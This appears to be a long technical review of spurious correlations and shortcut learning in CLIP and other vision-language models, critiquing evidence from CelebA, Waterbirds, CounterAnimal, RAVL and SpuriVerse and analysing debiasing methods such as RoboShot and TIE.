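The term *ū* · *h* is the same for every photograph and acts as a threshold offset. The other term contains all the information the classifier uses about a particular person's hair. If "not" barely changes the text encoder's output, *h* mostly reflects incidental differences in wording. The part of the score that depends on hair colour may then be very small, while the offset can still be large enough to put most photographs in one class.

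"Dark hair" avoids the negation but doesn't describe everyone in the non-blond class. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* also uses this phrase, in prompts such as "a photo of a woman celebrity with dark hair", under headings that include "Black Hair". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) counted the labels on 10,136 CelebA faces, of which 8,530 are not labelled blond. If the hair labels don't overlap, about 29% of these 8,530 have black hair, 25% have brown hair and 10% are grey-haired or bald. The remaining 36% have none of these labels. Neither the blond prompt nor the dark-hair prompt fits a grey-haired man, so his classification may depend mostly on the offset.

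The two sets of results for ViT-L/14 are consistent with a large difference in offset. Zhang and Ré's average and worst-group accuracy imply that their classifier mislabelled at least 4,600 of the 17,302 non-blond people as blond. Dehdashtian and colleagues' results imply at most about 2,475 such errors. Different prompts could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the experiments.

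### How reliable are the labels?

Blondness has no sharp boundary. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) calls it "semi-subjective", like youth. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two disagreed about blond hair in 101 photographs, gender in 23 and eyeglasses in 3.

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and compared the published labels within each pair. The blond label differed in 112 pairs, or 2.2%. If the same share of blond labels had been assigned at random, about 1,350 pairs would have differed. If errors were independent within each pair, the 2.2% disagreement rate would mean that about 1.1% of the labels are wrong.

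The same calculation applied to the two annotators gives an error rate of about 5%. The likely reason for the difference is that duplicate faces reveal inconsistent labelling but not a consistently odd definition. If CelebA's labellers always called a certain shade of light brown "blond", both photographs in a pair would have the same questionable label.

*MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's labels with the judgement of three evaluators, who examined 50 photographs labelled blond and 50 labelled not blond. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are all 94%, so the evaluators disagreed with three labels in each set. A classifier that always agreed with the evaluators would therefore score about 94% in each class against CelebA's labels. With only 50 photographs in each set, three disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

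The limit could be much lower for blond men because there are so few of them. If labellers wrongly marked just 1% of the roughly 7,500 men without blond hair as blond, 75 of the 180 photographs in the blond group would be mislabelled. A classifier that recognised every man's hair colour correctly would then score only 58% on that group. The real share of wrong labels is probably much smaller, because Qwen2-VL's answers match the blond label for 96.6% of blond men. However, this is a weak check because Qwen2-VL tends to answer "yes". *SpurLens* also notes that when the model's answer and the label differ, the hair colour is often ambiguous even to humans.

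### Sampling error and the lowest of four accuracies

An accuracy of 74% measured on 180 photographs has a standard error of

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{180}}\approx 0.033,
$$

or 3.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 68% to 80%. This assumes 180 independent photographs. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so the group probably contains several pictures of the same man, and CLIP is likely to repeat its mistakes on him. If each man appeared three times and the correlation between results for the same man were 0.5, the standard error would be 4.6 points. For the 9,767 women without blond hair, the simple formula gives only 0.4 points. A reader can't judge the precision of a worst-group score without knowing which group it comes from.

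Taking the minimum also introduces a downward bias. Write *p<sub>g</sub>* for the accuracy that a model would have on an unlimited supply of photographs from group *g*, and *p̂<sub>g</sub>* for its accuracy on the test split. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat p_g\right]\le \min_g p_g .
$$

Measured worst-group accuracy is too low on average, because an unlucky selection of photographs in one group can lower it, but a lucky selection can't raise it above the accuracy of the next-worst group. Suppose blond men and women without blond hair both had a true accuracy of 74%, with the other two groups far ahead. The women's measured accuracy would hardly vary, but the men's would fall below 74% about half the time, so the expected worst-group accuracy would be about 72.7%. The bias is small when one group is clearly the worst and larger when several small groups have similarly low accuracy.

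Testing more models doesn't remove this error, because they are all scored on the same 180 photographs of blond men. If those photographs happen to be unusually hard, they may lower the scores of all 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested.

### Evidence that CLIP uses gendered features

CLIP's embeddings certainly encode gender. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), CLIP sorted CelebA's training photographs into men and women with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 for each. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) claims that plots of CLIP's embeddings reveal spurious correlations in both Waterbirds and CelebA, though it mostly discusses birds. Clusters of men and women in such a plot would show that the embeddings encode gender, but gender affects the hair classifier only if the difference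 between the embeddings of the two hair prompts points partly in the direction that separates men from women.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some support for a link between blond hair and gender in CLIP. It uses an autoencoder, a network that here breaks an embedding into separately adjustable concepts. Changing the strength of the concept "blondes" revealed an association with women in a CLIP-based gender classifier, which shows that blond hair influences judgements of gender. Testing whether gender influences judgements of hair would require different prompts and a different change to the embedding.

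Wu and Cai argue that CLIP uses features such as the eyes and nose when judging hair colour. They show maps in which the face, and sometimes only the face, influences the answer. They also gave CLIP only the part of each picture outside the hair. Across a random sample of 1,500 images, this part tended to favour the same hair prompt as the full image.

The experiment with the hair removed is the better evidence because it shows that something outside the hair predicts CLIP's answer. That something needn't be gender, since eyebrows, skin tone and lighting can also indicate hair colour. The published comparison doesn't separate men from women, so the same correlation could exist among women alone. Wu and Cai also support their claims about CLIP with maps from Serianni and colleagues, but those maps come from networks trained on CelebA.

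An edited-image test would come closer to the random assignment in Waterbirds. An evaluator would edit a blond woman's face to look like a man's, leave the hair pixels unchanged and count how often CLIP's answer changed from "blond" to "not blond". Because both versions would have the same hair, its shade and length could not explain the result. The test could also use all 2,480 blond women instead of 180 men. Neither Wu and Cai nor Serianni and colleagues ran such a test.

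Editing the photograph might itself change CLIP's prediction, so the evaluator would also need a control in which another woman's face replaces the original. Long hair would still suggest a woman after the edit, so the test would measure only the effect of the face, not of all the gender cues in the photograph.

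## How can one find out which shortcuts pretraining taught a model?

To call one of CLIP's errors a shortcut learned in pretraining, we need to know that an attribute was correlated with the class in the pretraining data and that the model uses that attribute to classify. CLIP's pretraining data aren't public, so outsiders can't check for the correlation.

It is easier to show that a model uses the background than to find out where it learned to. For example, disabling the components that respond to places reduced the background's effect on one CLIP model when it was tested on Waterbirds, but we can't tell from that result where the model learned to use the background.

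### Attribution maps and embedding plots

An attribution map is a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's output. GradCAM, a common way to make one, weights each feature in a chosen layer by how strongly it affects the score for a class, then adds up the weighted features at each location. You et al. applied GradCAM to the four stages of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. The early maps highlighted broad areas, while the last one highlighted a very small area, often in the background instead of on the bird. You et al. concluded that CLIP relies on spurious attributes.

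*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion from similar maps and also reported all four group accuracies for two pretrained CLIP models. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, along with the class separation *d*, background effect *b* and threshold offset *t* from the signal-detection model used earlier.

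| CLIP version | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | *d* | *b* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 93.4 | 1.49 | 1.39 | −0.06 |
| ViT-L/14, larger input images | 55.6 | 34.0 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 1.74 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The ResNet-50 has the pattern we would expect from a strong background effect and almost no offset. The larger model's worst-group accuracy is even lower, but mostly for another reason. It misclassifies 44% of waterbirds even with water behind them, so it has a large offset towards "landbird". In the fitted model, removing this offset would raise its worst-group accuracy to about 67%, while removing the background effect would raise it only to about 45%. The fit has errors of up to 6 points, well below the difference of about 22 points between these two figures. GradCAM can't reveal such an offset,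 because it isn't tied to any particular part of the image.

Yang and colleagues also put a number on the maps. They measured the overlap (IoU) between a map *M* and a box *B* around the bird, then compared the map for the correct class *y* with the map for the other class *y′*:

$$
\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)} .
$$

The average for the pretrained ResNet-50 was 0.507. With two classes, a value of 0.5 means that the "waterbird" and "landbird" maps overlap the bird equally. That would happen if both maps missed the bird or if both covered it, so the evidence that the model relies on backgrounds comes from the example pictures, not from this number.

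The map scores and the accuracies can also move in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 version with group DRO, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 73.7%, but worst-group AIoU fell from 0.479 to 0.274. They took this to mean that the model was often right for the wrong reasons. It could also mean that GradCAM doesn't track what determines the answer, and they acknowledge that its maps may not match the model's attention perfectly.

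Embedding plots provide weaker evidence. You et al. used t-SNE and UMAP, which project embeddings into two dimensions while keeping similar images close together where possible. CLIP's embeddings of the Waterbirds images separated more clearly by background than by bird. But the background fills most of each picture, and a model trained to match captions to photographs has to represent scenes. As with gender in CelebA, finding the background in the embeddings doesn't show that it affects classification with the two class prompts.

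They also argued that the plot for pretrained CLIP looks like the plot for CLIP after ordinary training on Waterbirds, which is known to produce shortcuts. But in their method, ordinary training changes only CLIP's final projection layer. If they made the plot the same way, the two models share nearly all their weights, so we would expect the plots to look alike regardless of what pretraining taught CLIP.

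The two teams disagree about CelebA. Yang and colleagues left the dataset out because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, and inferred that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour. This conclusion doesn't follow either, because an offset towards "blond" could have hidden the link.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested their attributions more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each embedding into a few components out of many thousands, and estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity between an image and a prompt. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of component *j* and *y* the similarity, the estimate is

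$$
R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.
$$

They then set components to zero, starting with those that had the highest estimates. The similarity fell faster than when they ranked the components by other methods, so the estimates do identify the components that the score depends on.

Dreyer and colleagues looked for images that scored highly for an ImageNet class to which they didn't belong, and in which some component contributed far more than it usually does for that class. They found over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

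- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine;
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat";
- writing that appears in the picture;
- spurious visual correlations.

Prompt-based classifiers were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, but did worse with ambiguous words and writing. Problems with words therefore account for some of the failures found by examining the image embedding. The robustness result agrees with Zhang and Ré's comparison on CelebA, where a linear probe did far worse than the prompts.

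All these methods examine a finished network, so they give evidence about which shortcuts a model uses but not about how it acquired them. For example, a GradCAM map that highlights a lake would look the same whether CLIP had learned from photographs to associate ducks with lakes or had matched the lake to the "water" in "waterbird".

### Building a test from CLIP's own errors

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, let a CLIP model's errors determine which backgrounds to test. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, consists of real photographs, and they built it in four steps:

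1. They took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.
2. They removed photographs that showed the wrong species, had damaged pixels, contained several kinds of object or hid much of the animal.
3. They labelled each background by hand, choosing from 14 categories such as snow, grass, water and sky, and dropped photographs that were hard to label.
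4. They classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection like LAION-2B. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became its "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest became its "hard" group.

The resulting dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The ViT-B/32 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. It recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 93.6% of black swans on water and 68.9% on earth.

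Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models, along with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table shows some of their results in per cent.

| Image encoder | Trained on | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
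| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst, so that model was bound to show a drop. They say they did this deliberately, to test for CLIP's correlations. They also report that the drop recurs in CLIP models with other encoders and other pretraining data, and that classifiers trained on ImageNet are affected less.

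With about 146 photographs per group on average, an accuracy difference between two backgrounds has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so many differences would pass the 5-point threshold by chance. Those chance differences should disappear in a new model. For ViT-B/32, the accuracy drop shrinks from 30.2 points to about 24 when the pretraining data change, so part of the original drop may well be due to selection, but most of it remains.

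The drop might recur across CLIP models simply because the hard photographs are harder, for example because the animals are blurred or distant. The ImageNet classifiers also lose between 8 and 20 points. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group helps account for this difficulty. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-trained VGG-11 both get about 73% of the easy photographs and 56% of the hard ones right, so this CLIP model shows no extra drop. But OpenAI's ViT-L/14 does 4.7 points worse on the hard group than an ImageNet classifier with nearly the same easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues fitted a line through each family of models and found the ImageNet classifiers more robust overall, but the advantage is modest and varies from model to model.

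The backgrounds were not randomly assigned, either. The easy group shows flamingos on water and the hard group shows them against the sky, where many are probably flying with their necks and legs stretched out. Accuracy on vultures is higher against the sky than in trees. In both cases the animal's posture changes with the background, so the drop in accuracy combines the two effects. Images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds avoid this problem, but they look unnatural.

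CounterAnimal also comes closer than attribution maps to showing where a shortcut came from, because it lets one compare models that share an encoder architecture but learned from different data. For ViT-L/14, the drop is 16.0 points after pretraining on LAION-2B and 9.4 on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection. Dataset size alone seems to matter little, since going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by less than 2 points for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Something in the data therefore affects the drop, but the collections differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of how often polar bears appear on snow.

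LAION is public, so researchers could count how often captions mention an animal together with a setting. But captions often leave out the background, so a proper count would also need labels for what the images show.

### Planting a correlation on purpose

Researchers can add a known correlation to a small dataset and train CLIP on that dataset, since they can't control what people post on the web. The experiments here fine-tune a pretrained model in this way to test whether CLIP's contrastive training turns a correlation in the data into a shortcut.

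Wang and colleagues first worked this out for a simplified model. An image has a class *y* and a background *a*, each either +1 or −1, and the two agree with probability *p*. The image and its caption both derive from an object feature with mean *y* and a background feature with mean *μa*, whose standard deviations are *σ*<sub>obj</sub> and *σ*<sub>bg</sub>. They assume linear encoders, a simplified version of CLIP's training objective, a large dataset, a *p* close to 1 and a background feature that is strong enough relative to the object feature. The zero-shot error rate on images whose background disagrees with the class is then at least about 1 − Φ(*κ*), where

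$$
\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2)^2\,\sigma_{\text{obj}}^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\,\sigma_{\text{bg}}^2}} .
$$

For example, with *σ*<sub>obj</sub> = 1, *σ*<sub>bg</sub> = 0.5, *μ* = 2 and *p* = 0.95, *κ* is −0.33 and the model misclassifies at least 63% of the mismatched images. The theorem shows that matching images to captions doesn't automatically protect against shortcuts. It assumes the correlation in the data, so it can't be used to determine whether web data contain such a correlation.

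Wang and colleagues checked the idea on ColoredCOCO, which has pictures of nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In the training split, 80% of the pictures in each class had that class's own background colour, and in the test data the colours no longer matched the classes. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with CLIP's contrastive objective and compared them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder. The contrastive models were not meaningfully more robust. Naming the background colour in the captions, which might have taught the model to keep object and colour apart, didn't help either.

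Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) planted correlations on a much larger scale in *RAVL*. To pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, they added a red rectangle that tended to accompany one class. For everyday photographs, they sampled images so that two things, such as a person and a couch, tended to appear together. They fine-tuned CLIP on each of the 620 resulting datasets three times, with different random seeds, and then repeated the procedure with a second version of CLIP.

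They then checked whether each model had learned the planted correlation. They measured how much accuracy fell on images of the associated class when the feature was missing, and the largest fall among the other classes when it was present. They kept a model only if both falls exceeded 10 points for all three seeds, which left 654 models.

Two versions of CLIP, 620 datasets and three seeds give 3,720 fine-tuned models, of which only about 18% passed. The share was nearly half with red rectangles but about 12% with everyday photographs. Some of the planted correlations may have been weak, and the criterion is strict. But Varma and colleagues had put all of these correlations into the data themselves, and most of the models still did not consistently show a 10-point effect. So for CLIP on Waterbirds, even a complete count of ducks on lakes in the pretraining data wouldn't establish that the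 model uses lakes to recognise ducks.

The 654 remaining models can be used to test methods that search for shortcuts, because the planted feature behind each model's errors is known. Each method ranked the same image regions by how likely they were to contain that feature. The table gives the average percentage of the ten top-ranked regions that contained it.

| Method | All 654 models | 168 models with falls above 40 points |
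|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| Spurious-Aware Detection | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| RaVL | 61.8 | 91.1 |

Domino, George and Distilling Failures look for groups of images with many errors. They did no better than a random order, though Varma and colleagues had to adapt them from whole images to regions. Yang and colleagues' Spurious-Aware Detection compares accuracy with and without each feature. It did no better than chance across all the models, and found the planted feature less than half the time even when the effect was very large.

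Varma and colleagues' method, RaVL, also starts from differences in accuracy. It gives less weight to a feature that appears in very few or nearly all images, since such a feature can't account for many errors. It then checks whether the suspected region is the part of each misclassified image that best matches the wrong class. On everyday photographs with one version of CLIP, the plain accuracy difference scored 21.2%, the weighted difference 40.9% and the full method 46.0%.

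These figures show that many features are associated with large differences in accuracy even though the model has not learned them as shortcuts. They don't mean that most low scores on Waterbirds have been misread, because testing a suspected cue is easier than finding an unknown one among many candidates. Someone who had only CLIP's errors on Waterbirds and didn't know how the dataset was made would have trouble identifying the background as the cause. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy also falls when a legitimate feature is missing, such as the yellow colour of a taxi, and their method needs a person to decide which features are legitimate.

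Varma and colleagues also ran RaVL on 12 publicly available models whose shortcuts were unknown. They concluded that all 12 had learned spurious correlations, because the measured differences were never zero. But their measure adds up absolute differences in accuracy, so chance alone would almost always make it positive. CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the 12, recognised fast-food restaurants 48.2 points more often when the picture contained a shop sign. However, a sign is good evidence that a building is a restaurant, and a photograph without one may be harder for people to classify too.

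### Testing a suspected cue with constructed images

When vision-language models answer written questions, their errors aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to label possible spurious features throughout such models' training data, so they started from the models' errors instead.

GPT-4o made 11,225 errors on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of these errors might come from a spurious cue, and it picked 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

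For each remaining error, they generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same. They kept the error if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 correlations. Each includes the original picture and the ten generated pictures with the cue, which makes 1,364 questions in all.

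These constructed images are the most useful part of the design because they test the cue directly. The final set excludes more than a third of the errors that human reviewers had attributed to a spurious cue. A reviewer's plausible explanation, such as an umbrella or a lake in the picture, is therefore not enough to show that the cue caused the error.

The test is still fairly lenient. With ten pictures on each side, 30 points is a difference of three correct answers. A model that had a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, would reach the 30-point mark by chance 13% of the time. At least one of three such models would reach it about 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be accidental, though models with accuracy near 0% or 100% would produce fewer false alarms.

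Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 124 original pictures, the highest accuracy was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the constructed pictures with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, reached 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

Accuracy on the original pictures is low partly because the set includes only pictures that GPT-4o had got wrong. The ordinary questions aren't a clean comparison either, because they cover different things. The effect of a cue is the difference in performance between pictures of the same scene with and without it. Yang and colleagues used this difference to choose the correlations but left it out of their main table of results.

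Instructing GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. At least some of these errors therefore depend on how the evaluator words the prompt, as they do for CLIP.

SpuriVerse provides little evidence about where the errors come from. Yang and colleagues classify 37% of the 124 correlations as "visual predominance", in which the most conspicuous object distracts the model from the one in question. Others involve things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person. A model could make both kinds of mistake without any misleading correlation in its pretraining data. A third of the cases involve objects often seen together, which makes them more like the pairing of ducks with water.

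### Is habitat a spurious cue on the web?

Habitat is useful for identifying real birds, although we have so far assumed that using the background is a fault. Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen point out in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) that ornithologists treat habitat as one of four main keys to identifying a bird, along with its size and shape, its colour pattern and its behaviour.

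They tested whether habitat also helps CLIP. They added descriptions of the bird's appearance to each species name in the prompts, with or without a description of where it lives, and took the descriptions mostly from a bird guide. On NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs, appearance and habitat together raised average accuracy by 2.73 points over the names alone. Habitat contributed about 0.9 points of that gain, and appearance contributed the rest.

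Adding habitat to the prompts raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average across NABirds and CUB. The gain is small, but accuracy rose in all 18 combinations of dataset, CLIP model and type of description. A useful control would be to add another species' habitat, to check that the gain comes from the information and not from longer prompts.

Removing the birds from photographs gives a better idea of how much the background reveals about a bird's species. Nguyen and colleagues did this to CUB's test photographs and filled the gaps with matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs still chose the right species from 200 for 5.5% of the edited ones, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Outlines left by the removal may have helped the model, but the backgrounds of ordinary bird photographs probably carry some information about the species.

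A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for CLIP. Suppose that on the web, waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 80% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds have water behind them, while the rest have land. A classifier is given a photo of a bird on land, and the bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by 3 to 1. A land background is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, so the combined odds of "waterbird" are 0.67 to 1 and the best answer is "landbird". That answer would be right 60% of the time on the web, but only 25% of the time in a test where half of each kind of bird appears on each background, because the background there is unrelated to the kind of bird.

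The classifier in this example combines evidence from the bird and the background in the way that suits the data it learned from, rather than using the background in place of the bird. The test then makes the background uninformative. Water is still a spurious cue in the sense that it doesn't define a waterbird. But a background effect in CLIP may reflect a sensible use of web data, and it is harmful only where bird and background are no longer correlated.

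Training a model to rely less on the background can slightly lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on additional pictures in which they had pasted birds onto unsuitable habitats. Its accuracy on CUB photographs with the background blacked out rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, while its accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell from 86.8% to 86.3%. A second network gained 5.3 points on the blacked-out photographs and lost 0.3 on the ordinary ones. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often users will show the model birds outside their normal habitats.

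## When a debiasing method raises the score, has it removed a shortcut?

Several methods adjust CLIP's images, prompts or embeddings without retraining it, and their papers usually present a higher worst-group accuracy as evidence of less bias. In the signal-detection model, a method can raise that score by increasing the class separation *d*, or by shrinking the background effect *b* or the threshold offset *t*. Only a smaller *b* means the background influences the answer less. Balasubramanian and colleagues published all four group accuracies before and after their ablation, which showed that *b* had fallen. For the four methods below, the papers report only worst-group and average accuracy, so we have to infer what changed.

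RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, removes directions from the image embeddings. TIE, introduced by Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, shifts the image embeddings, and its variant TIE\* handles images without background labels. *SAGE* selects a prompt template for each image. SegDebias, by Wu and Cai, edits the part of the picture outside the bird or the hair. The table shows ViT-L/14 accuracies in per cent before and after applying each method.

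| Method | What it alters | What it needs to know | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst group | CelebA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Image embeddings | Irrelevant attributes, named by a language model | 27.3 → 45.2 | 88.7 → 79.9 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 80.6 → 85.5 |
| TIE | Image embeddings | The attribute's name and its value for every image | 31.9 → 78.8 | 83.7 → 84.1 | 73.4 → 84.6 | 81.2 → 86.2 |
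| TIE\* | Image embeddings | The attribute's name | 31.9 → 61.6 | 83.7 → 79.0 | 73.4 → 82.0 | 81.2 → 84.3 |
| SAGE | Prompts | Nothing about the attribute | 27.6 → 47.8 | 88.6 → 90.2 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 80.5 → 85.7 |
| SegDebias | Pixels | Which part of the picture defines the class | 45.3 → 71.6 | 84.4 → 88.2 | 72.8 → 81.6 | 87.6 → 85.1 |

### RoboShot: removing a direction

Adila and colleagues ask a language model to list the spurious differences between the two classes. If it answers "water background" and "land background", CLIP's text encoder embeds both phrases. The difference between the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v*. RoboShot removes *v* from the image embedding *û*, then strengthens a direction *u* that the language model has named as a true difference, such as short against long beaks:

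$$
\hat u \leftarrow \hat u-(\hat u\cdot v)\,v,\qquad\qquad \hat u\leftarrow \hat u+(\hat u\cdot u)\,u .
$$

Let *h* be the waterbird prompt's embedding minus the landbird prompt's, so that CLIP answers "waterbird" when *û* · *h* is positive. If *ū* is the average image embedding, removing *v* turns this score into

$$
\hat u\cdot h-(\bar u\cdot v)(v\cdot h)-\big((\hat u-\bar u)\cdot v\big)(v\cdot h).
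$$

The last term varies between images. It shrinks the background effect if *v* tracks the background, and it also lowers the class separation if *v* carries information about the bird. The middle term is the same for every image, so it moves the threshold, and nothing in the method keeps it at zero. RoboShot can therefore change the background effect, the class separation and the threshold.

Adila and colleagues have evidence that the background effect fell. They measured each image's margin, which is its similarity to the correct prompt minus its similarity to the wrong one. Removing the directions raised the margins of birds on an unusual background and lowered those of birds on their usual one. A threshold shift alone couldn't do this. Both sets contain 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds, so adding a constant to every score would change their average margins equally.

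A second set of results helps show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the background, which the margins alone don't show. Lu and colleagues also tested RoboShot on ViT-L/14 and report the same worst-group accuracy as the original paper, 45.2%, but an average of 64.4% instead of 79.9%. The simplest explanation is that the predictions were the same, but the original paper weighted the groups by their training shares and the later one by their test shares. In that case, both averages fit only if accuracy is between 45% and 48% for landbirds on water and between 45% and 56% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy is therefore nearly equal in the two mismatched groups, so the offset is close to zero. If accuracy is also about equal in the two matched groups, it is near 82% in each, and the background effect is still 0.9 to 1.0.

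Before any adjustment, ViT-L/14 has a large offset towards "landbird". Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% and an average of 83.7% for this model. If that average weights the groups by their test shares, repeating the earlier error count gives an accuracy of at least 77.6% for landbirds on water, against 31.9% for waterbirds on land, and puts *t* at 0.6 or more. (The earlier count treated the 88.7% from Adila and colleagues as a plain average, which now looks doubtful, but the newer figures lead to the same conclusion.) Part of RoboShot's gain on ViT-L/14 therefore probably came from removing an offset. The comparison is approximate because the unmodified model may have had slightly different prompts.

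### When removing the background doesn't help

On ALIGN, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues explain that ALIGN's text encoder places the harmful and helpful phrases too close together to distinguish, and the image embeddings collapse when RoboShot is applied. In the signal-detection model, this would be a loss of class separation, because removing what the text encoder represents as background also removes what distinguishes the birds. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that ALIGN ignores backgrounds.

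The choice of direction matters for CLIP too. In another test, Adila and colleagues removed only the directions for "land" and "water". Worst-group accuracy rose from 29.6% to 31.5% when they took the directions from the two words themselves. It rose to 55.1% when they averaged the embeddings of many related concepts to get each direction, while average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%. Testing only the single words might have suggested that CLIP hardly used the background.

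*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) offers a reason why directions taken from text can be unreliable. CLIP's embedding of "a photo of a camel" is close to its embeddings of desert pictures without camels, and the paper reports similar links between prompts that name the place and pictures that show the animal. A text direction for water may therefore partly encode ducks, in which case removing it would make ducks harder to recognise.

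They take the directions from photographs of backgrounds instead. If the columns of a matrix *B* are the embeddings of such photographs, their method replaces an image embedding *û* with

$$
\left(I-B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}\right)\hat u ,
$$

which removes everything that a combination of the background embeddings can reproduce. Dai and Joshi tried photographs ranging from random scenes to lakes and forests like those in Waterbirds, and the more closely related ones gave higher worst-group accuracy. This suggests that the content of the scene matters, and not just the act of removing something. But photographs of any kind may have much in common in CLIP's embedding space, so removing even a random scene could move the threshold.

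Dai and Joshi also erased the backgrounds from the Waterbirds pictures and classified the birds with ordinary prompts. In three CLIP models, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, fell for waterbirds on water, and changed little for landbirds on land. An offset can't explain both gains at once, so these results support a real background effect.

### TIE: a separate threshold for each background

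TIE embeds "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background" and scales each embedding to length 1. Call the results *v*<sub>water</sub> and *v*<sub>land</sub>. For every image with background *a*, it then subtracts a fixed multiple of the matching vector:

$$
\hat u\leftarrow \hat u-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\text{average of } \hat u\cdot v_a \text{ over images with background } a .
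$$

TIE changes the score from *û* · *h* to *û* · *h* − λ<sub>*a*</sub>(*v<sub>a</sub>* · *h*). It subtracts the same amount from every image with a given background, which in effect gives each background its own threshold. The difference between the amounts for the two backgrounds changes *b*, and their mean changes *t*. TIE can't change *d*, because it shifts the scores of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background equally.

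Lu and colleagues derive the shift from a theoretical model in which it is the best possible shift. That model places the two classes at +1 and −1 and the two backgrounds at +1 and −1, so it contains no threshold offset. The theory therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a gain in practice comes from correcting such an offset.

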